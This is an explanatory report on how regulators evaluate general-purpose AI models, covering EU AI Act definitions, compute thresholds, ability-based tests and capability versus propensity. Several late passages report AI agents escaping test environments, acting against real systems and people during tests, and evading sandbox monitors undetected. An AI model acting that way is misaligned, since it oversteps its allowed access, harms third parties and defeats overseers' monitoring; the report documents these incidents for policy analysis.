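# Evaluating the broad capabilities of general-purpose AI models for regulation

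## What regulators test general-purpose AI models for

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. A single model can draft letters, write software, advise on chemistry and work for hours on an assigned task. Governments want to know what these models can do because some of the abilities that make them useful, such as finding flaws in software, would also help an attacker. They find out through evaluation, the systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities or weak points before or after its release.

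Researchers and developers first evaluated AI models to compare them, but evaluations now carry legal weight. The European Commission can test a model and fine its developer, and US agencies test some models before release on formally voluntary terms. How much a government learns from a test depends on what it tests for, and older product law offers less guidance on that choice than one might expect.

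### Testing a product for its intended use

Product regulation usually starts from the manufacturer's statement of what a product is for. If a manufacturer declares that a program is for finding tumours in chest X-rays, that purpose determines nearly everything about the test. Testers collect X-rays from the kind of patients the hospital will see, and radiologists mark the tumours. The testers then count how many tumours the program misses and how many it reports where there are none. They don't need to test for unrelated abilities, such as writing fraudulent emails. The test produces two error rates, which a regulator can compare with a limit.

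The EU's 2024 AI Act adopted this logic. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". CEE Legal Matters traces this notion to EU product safety law. Requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight apply to systems intended for "high-risk" contexts, such as medical devices and education (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) objected that the proposed law relied heavily on intended purpose while developers were building more and more systems that had none.

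A general-purpose model may well be able to read X-rays, but it will also read contracts, circuit diagrams and genetic code, and nobody can say which sample of tasks represents all the uses its buyers will find. Testers of an X-ray model can sample from the patients it is meant for, but a general-purpose model has no such known population. Testers can also infer almost nothing about how well it reads contracts from its error rate on X-rays.

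Lawyers have tried to stretch the old concept of intended purpose. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) quotes Commission guidance that says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, the Commission will deem high-risk uses part of its intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. That gives providers a reason to write exclusions. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some were already doing so in January 2025. An exclusion in the terms of service changes the provider's legal position but not the model's abilities.

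The alternative is to regulate the model as well as its applications. The reason, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, is that training establishes a model's capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. If that is right, a regulator could inspect and pass every product individually and still not know what the underlying model can do.

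### Models, systems and agents

Testing "the model underneath" requires a boundary between the model and everything else, which is less settled than the statutes suggest. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which were vague or borrowed. They propose definitions for the neural networks now in use that are easy to apply. An **AI model** is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how a computer uses them. An **AI system** is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that a company places before every user's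 question are part of the system, as is a database that the model can search.

The distinction between a model and the application built on it matters because legal duties depend on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may have stayed in the model. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a company that builds its own model into its own product must meet the obligations for models as well as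 those for systems.

The boundary between a model and the system around it creates a practical problem for testers. They can only get answers from a model by putting it inside some system, so the score reflects both the model and that system.

The most important thing testers add is a **scaffold**, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold might pass sums to a calculator. A more complex one lets the model open a browser, run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. A model that pursues a goal over many steps like this is an **agent**. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the Act's rules for both apply. Agents also make testing riskier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute,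 a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Much testing, whether of agents or of simple question-answering, relies on a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. As with a school exam, the scores become less reliable if the questions leak. Some benchmarks cover many subjects, while a **domain-specific evaluation** tests skills tied to one area of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In cybersecurity, this is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get past a system's defences and retrieve hidden text.

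### Three jobs for an evaluation

Regulators use evaluations to decide which models a law covers, to judge whether a particular model may enter or stay on the market, and to check what a developer has claimed about its own model. One test can't do all three jobs, although people often discuss them as if it could. The main reason is that a mistake has different consequences in each job.

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a cheap way to decide which models it covers, because regulators have to sort every candidate, including models from firms that would rather go unnoticed. California uses training compute instead of a capability test. Schwab and colleagues report that its 2025 statute, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The federal government uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, under the White House's *Promoting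 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. With either method, it makes sense to include borderline models, because wrongly including one means some paperwork for its developer and perhaps a fuller examination, while one wrongly left out may not be examined.

Some invented numbers show how far that generosity can go. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them can do something dangerous. A cheap screen catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980, which is 98 models. Of the 117 flagged models, the share that are dangerous is

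19 / (19 + 98) ≈ 0.16

This works quite well as a screen. The regulator can set aside 883 models, only one of which is dangerous. But if the regulator banned all 117 flagged models, about five in six bans would hit a harmless model. For nine in ten bans to be correct, the screen's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. A second, more careful test of the 117 could wrongly flag about 2 percent of the harmless ones and still reach nine in ten, because dangerous models are less rare in this group. That holds only if the second test catches all 19 dangerous models and does not repeat the first test's mistakes, which is hard to achieve when both tests use similar questions.

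Judging a particular model therefore needs much stronger evidence. In June 2026, the evidence behind one such decision was disputed. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from the developer Anthropic. The company suspended both for everyone a day later, and the department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) describes these events. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "standardless" and its technical basis contested. He objected more to how the decision was made than to the government having the power to make it. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month for a government power to block models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky.

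The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the executive produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it orders a company to suspend a model already in public use. The EU requires less evidence in emergencies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the developer has broken the law. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission can therefore ban a model temporarily on weaker evidence than it needs to fine the developer. This is defensible because a regulator can lift an interim ban but cannot undo a catastrophe,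 though a developer whose model proves harmless cannot recover the time it was off the market. Requiring a finding of ongoing harm, on the other hand, leaves regulators little room to act on a test result before anyone is hurt.

Checking a developer's claims means finding out whether the developer tested properly and reported honestly, so the checker needs the same version of the model and the details of the original set-up. A reported score is fairly easy to confirm by running the test again. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is harder to confirm, because one success refutes it but a hundred failures may only mean that the checker did not try hard enough. A careless check can then give official support to a false claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

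In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings may follow. The incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although the Act's exemption for research makes that uncertain. The case concerns what the companies did to find and contain the risk, so a new capability score would not settle it.

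The three jobs also interfere with one another. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop disclosing information to a testing agency if it can lead to a ban, so it wants review thresholds that do not depend on voluntary disclosure. The June order expressly authorises no licensing requirement, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from an advocacy group, treats the two episodes as parts of one licensing regime. Whether or not that label fits, a developer deciding how openly to cooperate with a voluntary test now has to consider that the result could keep its model off the market.

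### Who tests what in December 2026

Responsibility for testing in the United States is split between agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered" by the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, separately evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The White House finalised the rules for the federal programme in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

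| Who | What it tests | On what footing |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | General-purpose models, directly or through appointed experts | Binding law; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| US agencies (NSA, CAISI) | Hacking ability (NSA); frontier models before release (CAISI) | Voluntary on paper |
| California | No capability test for coverage; the law counts training operations | Binding state law |
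| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities of advanced models, including agents | Publishes findings |

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction and excluding the United States and China. They found that only the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The other governments were mostly building the capacity to observe models, and almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

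A regulator with more power would still need to know which tests show what a general-purpose model can do across domains. Hacking is one domain among many, and the number of operations used to train a model is not direct evidence of its capabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. If a model scores high in chemistry and low in hacking, a regulator has no agreed way to infer from those two scores how it will perform in its thousands of other uses.

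## Generality: when a model counts as general-purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties concerning systemic risk apply only to a subset of these models, so a model that isn't general-purpose is exempt from those duties too, however dangerous it may be. The definition of a general-purpose model depends on the word "generality", which the Act does not define.

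### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition covers "an AI model", another term the Act leaves undefined, "including" models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The word "including" makes this kind of training an example, so a model trained another way can still qualify.

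Whether a model counts as general-purpose under the Act depends mostly on two conditions: it must have "significant generality", and it must "competently" handle many different tasks, which the Act calls "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not settle how many tasks make a wide range, how well the model must do them, or what makes two tasks distinct. For example, translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. The range of a model that only translates between a hundred languages could therefore be very wide or very narrow, depending on how its tasks are counted.

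The definition's remaining phrases are easier to apply. A model can qualify "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it doesn't matter whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Other companies must be able to integrate it into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", which is true of almost any model with an interface. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

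The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, guide interpretation without creating duties. Under recital 97, the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality and its ability to do many tasks. Recital 98 adds that regulators should treat a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Counting parameters under recital 98 won't always give the same result as testing what a model does, which recital 97 would require.

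### The Commission's compute and modality test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an "indicative criterion" because the Commission judged that it wasn't feasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose. Under this criterion, a model should count as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it and if it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

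For a typical large language model, the Commission gives this approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. Developers can calculate this before training starts, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent.

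The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality, and two of its own examples show why. It intended the threshold to match recital 98's size indicator of a billion parameters, and it listed eight unnamed models to justify the figure. One has 3.8 billion parameters, which meets the size indicator, but it took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and so falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on far more text.

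The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission raised it to 10²³ after concluding that the reference models below that level were academic or non-profit research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. The threshold was still 10²³ in July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

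The criterion has two exceptions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it can still qualify if it is exceptionally broad. The Commission gives nine examples of models outside the definition and says that six of them meet the criterion, including models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or set lyrics to music. It excludes these six because they are narrow, but its guidelines contain no method for measuring narrowness.

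Nobody needs a test to classify a speech transcription model. A harder case might be a mid-sized model trained mainly on legal documents that also chats passably and writes some code. Its developer could argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission would have to decide without a test. The guidelines do not bind developers or the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has left open using benchmarks later.

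### Measuring breadth by ability

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) proposes such a test. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

Burden and colleagues avoid counting tasks. They assume that the endless variety of tasks draws on a limited number of mental abilities, so that a model competent across those abilities can be expected to handle a wide range of tasks. Their starting point is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from human psychology, which arranges cognitive abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Earlier researchers had adapted that theory into 14 abilities relevant to AI, including memory, planning, navigation and modelling other minds. To keep testing manageable, Burden and colleagues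 cut the 14 to four:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out sensorimotor interaction, for instance, because a model can do a great deal of demanding intellectual work without a body.

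To measure the four, they use a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. An ordinary benchmark score depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model, so ADeLe rates the questions first.

Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven concern cognitive abilities and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, since both make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric runs from level 0, meaning no demand, to level 5 and above. For example, in one puzzle from psychology, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader is asked where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds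 and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus, where 1 would be perfect. That is good agreement, but five raters are a small group to base a legal test on.

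A tester then runs a model on all the questions and looks at one ability at a time. At each level of, say, logical reasoning, the tester discards the questions that make a higher demand of any other kind. Otherwise a model could fail an easy logic question because it also required advanced chemistry. The tester plots the success rate at each remaining level and fits an S-shaped curve, which can take the form

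P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences by this method, and it answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each level-5 question to the test would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. A developer or a critic can change a model's average by choosing easier or harder questions, so a regulator needs a measure that is hard to change this way.

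The 50 percent mark is a convention from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, but it fits poorly with the word "competently" in the Act. Few people would call an accountant competent if they got only half of their tax returns right. A regulator could require 90 percent instead, which lowers the qualifying level by about 2.2/k. If k is 1, a model with an ability of 4 reaches 90 percent only up to about level 1.8.

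The ratings help predict results on individual questions. According to Burden and colleagues, predictors built on them routinely scored 0.85 or higher on a standard scale, meaning that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the right one better odds at least 85 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that this approach outperformed other methods most clearly on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. According to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

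Since tools affect the score, Burden and colleagues want testers to decide in advance which tools to permit and to permit the same ones for every model. They also want tests to use the form of input and output the developer built the model for. Testers would give a speech model a spoken test, for example, and a model that handles several forms would need to show competence in only one of them.

### From four scores to one verdict

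The tester now has a score for each domain, and the law needs a yes or a no. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average, which differ in how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 4 and 1:

- arithmetic mean: (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.25
- geometric mean: (4 × 4 × 4 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 2.83
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) ≈ 2.29

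With a cut-off of 3, the model is general-purpose by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two means. A model that scored 3.25 in all four domains would have the same arithmetic mean and would pass on all three. A regulator could also skip averages and set a pass mark for each domain. The uneven model would then qualify if three passes were enough, but not if all four were required.

The choice depends on what generality means. A model that is weak in quantitative and logical reasoning will struggle with bookkeeping, programming, scheduling and much else, and it seems odd to let excellent reading comprehension make up for that. But even the best models have weaknesses, and a rule that allows none could let a developer escape the law because of a single one. Burden and colleagues suggest a rule of three domains out of four as one possibility. If a regulator prefers an average, they think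 the arithmetic mean may be reasonable because it is the simplest and, for the models they examined, gives almost the same results as other averages.

They examined fifteen, using data from Zhou and colleagues. The table shows ten of them.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
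| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

Real models have much more even scores than the invented one, so the kind of average hardly matters, but the cut-off matters a great deal. Eight of the fifteen models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5, whichever average is used.

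Burden and colleagues describe a cut-off of 4.0 as fitting regulatory expectations, and cite GPT-4o as an example of a model that people intuitively consider general-purpose and that this cut-off captures. Their own table, however, gives GPT-4o a score of 3.90. This may be a small slip, but it shows that a tenth of a point can exclude the model behind the most widely used chatbot of its day from the definition.

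A cut-off of 4.0 also conflicts with recital 98. Nine of the fifteen models are Llama models or DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a stronger one). All nine have at least a billion parameters, so they should count as general under the recital's size indicator, but only two do with a cut-off of 4.0. Burden and colleagues do not recommend a final figure and leave it to the authorities. Since o1 clears every cut-off they discuss, the choice matters mostly for smaller and more specialised models.

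### Human norms and the choice of domains

The levels come from rubrics, so a score of 4.0 has no obvious meaning outside the method. Burden and colleagues propose an extension that would give it one by tying the scale to human success rates. A question would be at level *l* if one person in 10^*l* could answer it, so one in 10 could answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 a level 3 question. The scores in the table do not include this extension.

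The plan works for the lower levels, where a few dozen people per question are enough, but it becomes impractical near the top. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, researchers who tested 100,000 people would still have about a 37 percent chance of finding nobody who could. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, they would need to test around 300,000 people on that one question. The averages for o1 are already above level 5.

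Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on questions of medium difficulty and extrapolating to harder ones, or recruiting experts for the hardest questions. Extrapolating makes the top of the scale depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating difficulty to success rate. Testing experts can show that someone can answer a question, but not how rare such people are. The results also depend on who is tested, since a physics question that most of the public can't answer may be routine for physics graduates.

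Even with perfect human data, a regulator would still have to decide what "competently" means, though the human scale would make the options clear. On the proposed scale, a task that half of all people can do is at level 0.3, and one that only one person in 10,000 can do is at level 4. Burden and colleagues mention both a "human-normed score of 50%" and a cut-off of 4.0 as possible standards. If the rubric levels matched human success rates, all fifteen models would pass at 0.3, including Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model with an average of 0.57, but only four would pass at 4.

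The choice of domains is just as open to dispute. Burden and colleagues concede that a different selection may be defensible. The underlying theory comes from statistical analysis of human test results, and its critics argue that it neglects creativity and practical problem-solving. One alternative is to derive the domains from data by finding clusters of tasks on which models tend to do well or badly together. But Zhou and colleagues note that the clusters researchers found this way changed within months as new models arrived, which would be awkward for a legal test. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that their team therefore fixed the abilities in advance. This keeps the measure stable, but someone has to choose the abilities.

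The choice of the four domains affects which models pass. None of ADeLe's five knowledge scales is among them. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while reasoning and abstraction improve in models trained to work through problems step by step. This probably explains why a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters ranks above a Llama model with 405 billion. If knowledge counted, the gap would probably shrink and might reverse. The four domains also leave out planning, a notable omission when developers increasingly sell models as agents.

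The four domains may also provide fewer than four separate pieces of evidence. In the ADeLe questions, demands for abstraction and logical reasoning tend to rise together, so a model strong in one will often look strong in the other. The good predictions came from the full set of ratings, so they don't show that four domains would predict as well. These problems don't make the framework worse than counting FLOP, which doesn't test what a model does. For ordinary language models near the threshold, the framework would give the Commission some evidence for judging a developer's claim to be an exception. But a regulator using it would have to defend the choice of domains as a policy decision.

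### ESM3, a model that is broad in one field

ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to predict structures, work out what a protein does or design proteins that do not exist in nature. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the AI Act covers ESM3.

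Some researchers think ESM3, a model that designs proteins, should count as general-purpose because it could help someone develop a biological weapon. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this subjective judgement on the model's documentation, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

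The Act's text could be read as either including or excluding ESM3 as a general-purpose model. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which meets the parameter threshold in recital 98, and developers can build it into many kinds of biological software. It also does a range of tasks with little retraining. But all of these tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough. Recital 99's examples of generated content are text, audio, images and video.

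ESM3 would probably not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, because it generates no human language and resembles the Commission's example of a model that only simulates weather or physical systems. The Commission could still apply its exception for unusually broad models, but only if it decided that protein work is a wide range of distinct tasks. The framework of Burden and colleagues would probably not help either, because it excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, and ADeLe's current rubrics cover only text.

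Compute may be a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the threshold. The Commission's formula gives a very different result for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens:

6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 771 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

That is well below the threshold, unless the developer trained on the data about fifteen times. The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while users reach the largest through an online service with safety filters. If the Commission only dropped the language condition, it might cover the largest version but still miss the smallest, which lacks those controls.

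Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines, for example by adding a test for breadth within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be designated for systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

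They prefer designation together with new guidelines, because the Commission could do both without new legislation. An amendment would take much longer, but it would address the underlying problem, which is that the Act applies its systemic-risk rules only to general-purpose models, even though a model can be dangerous without being general. Stretching the word "general" to cover ESM3 would make it less useful for its main purpose of picking out models whose uses nobody can list in advance.

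### When a modified model becomes a new one

Companies often modify general-purpose models, usually by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further on new data). At some point the result may be a different model, with a new provider responsible for it. For high-risk systems, one test under the Act is whether a change has altered the intended purpose, but that test doesn't help with a general-purpose model.

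The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the life of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicative criterion, with a threshold of more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the modification must use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that cannot determine or estimate the original compute uses a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of the higher threshold for models with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used.

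The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large. It chose one third because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring the change itself. They compare the four domain scores before and after the modification and add up the differences:

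distance = |before₁ − after₁| + |before₂ − after₂| + |before₃ − after₃| + |before₄ − after₄|

Suppose a company fine-tunes the uneven model from earlier, and its scores go from 4, 4, 4 and 1 to 4, 4, 4 and 3. The distance is the sum of the changes, which is 2. Changing all four scores by half a point would give the same distance. An alternative is to measure only the largest single change, which would be 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it takes account of every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. With a cut-off of 3 on the geometric mean, the fine-tuning would also make the model general-purpose, since its mean rises from 2.83 to 3.72.

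Two models can have identical scores and still answer individual questions differently. To pick this up, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, which compares the models' answers to multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would give the same answer about 65 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means that they always agree and 0 that they agree no more than unrelated models would. This measure detects narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the domain scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because those scores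 capture broad changes and regulators could reuse them from the original classification.

They set no threshold for either measure, which they regard as a matter of policy, but they describe how a regulator could check a shortcut such as the one-third rule. Researchers would apply a common type of modification in different amounts to several models, measure how much the scores changed, and adopt a compute threshold only if compute predicted the change. A single threshold may not suit every case, because some kinds of fine-tuning take far less compute than others, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Developers can also shrink a model without any training by storing its parameters less precisely, which may weaken it.

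All these measures can miss a change in what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a company might use very little compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, without changing its ability scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of its tendencies in future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring such tendencies, draws on ADeLe's ratings.

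## Capability: what a test result does and does not show

A model that refuses dangerous questions would score very differently on them after a company trained it to stop refusing. Its **capability** (what it can do when testers equip and prompt it properly) may be unchanged, but its **propensity** (what it tends to do when it has a choice) has changed. A regulator who treated the score from before this training as a measure of capability would wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

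### Capability, performance, propensity and risk

What testers observe directly is performance, the model's results on particular questions with particular instructions and tools. Performance mixes capability with propensity, as an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. Researchers told a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. A monitoring program checked its actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the model refused in 64 percent of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15 percent for models tested earlier. If refusals were as common in that sandbox as elsewhere, the share of all runs there that ended in an undetected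 escape was about

(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The 45 percent figure is the better guide to what the model can do, because a refusal is not evidence of how skilled the model is. The 16 percent figure describes what the model did when told to escape. Neither figure measures risk, which also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and which safeguards are running. AISI had switched the safeguards off, and the sandbox was a simulation.

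A capability test can also expose a propensity by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was the institute's standard practice then but no longer is. With so few runs, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent.

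*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* points out that tests of propensity often also measure capability when the situations vary in difficulty. A model that seldom does harm in a test may be well behaved, or the harmful tasks may have been too hard for it.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". Their use of "tried" doesn't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output.

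They include this condition because a model can succeed by accident. An appraiser who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake may be good at spotting forgeries, but she may also have seen these vases before and remembered the labels. Or she may be sorting them by condition, if the forgeries in this collection happen to be the shabby ones. Similarly, when a model answers 57 when asked to add 23 and 34, that isn't evidence that it can add if the user has just told it to answer 57 to everything.

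To tell these cases apart, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the question in ways that should change the answer and in ways that shouldn't. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. The tester discards the outputs that fail this check and counts successes among the rest. The check doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output.

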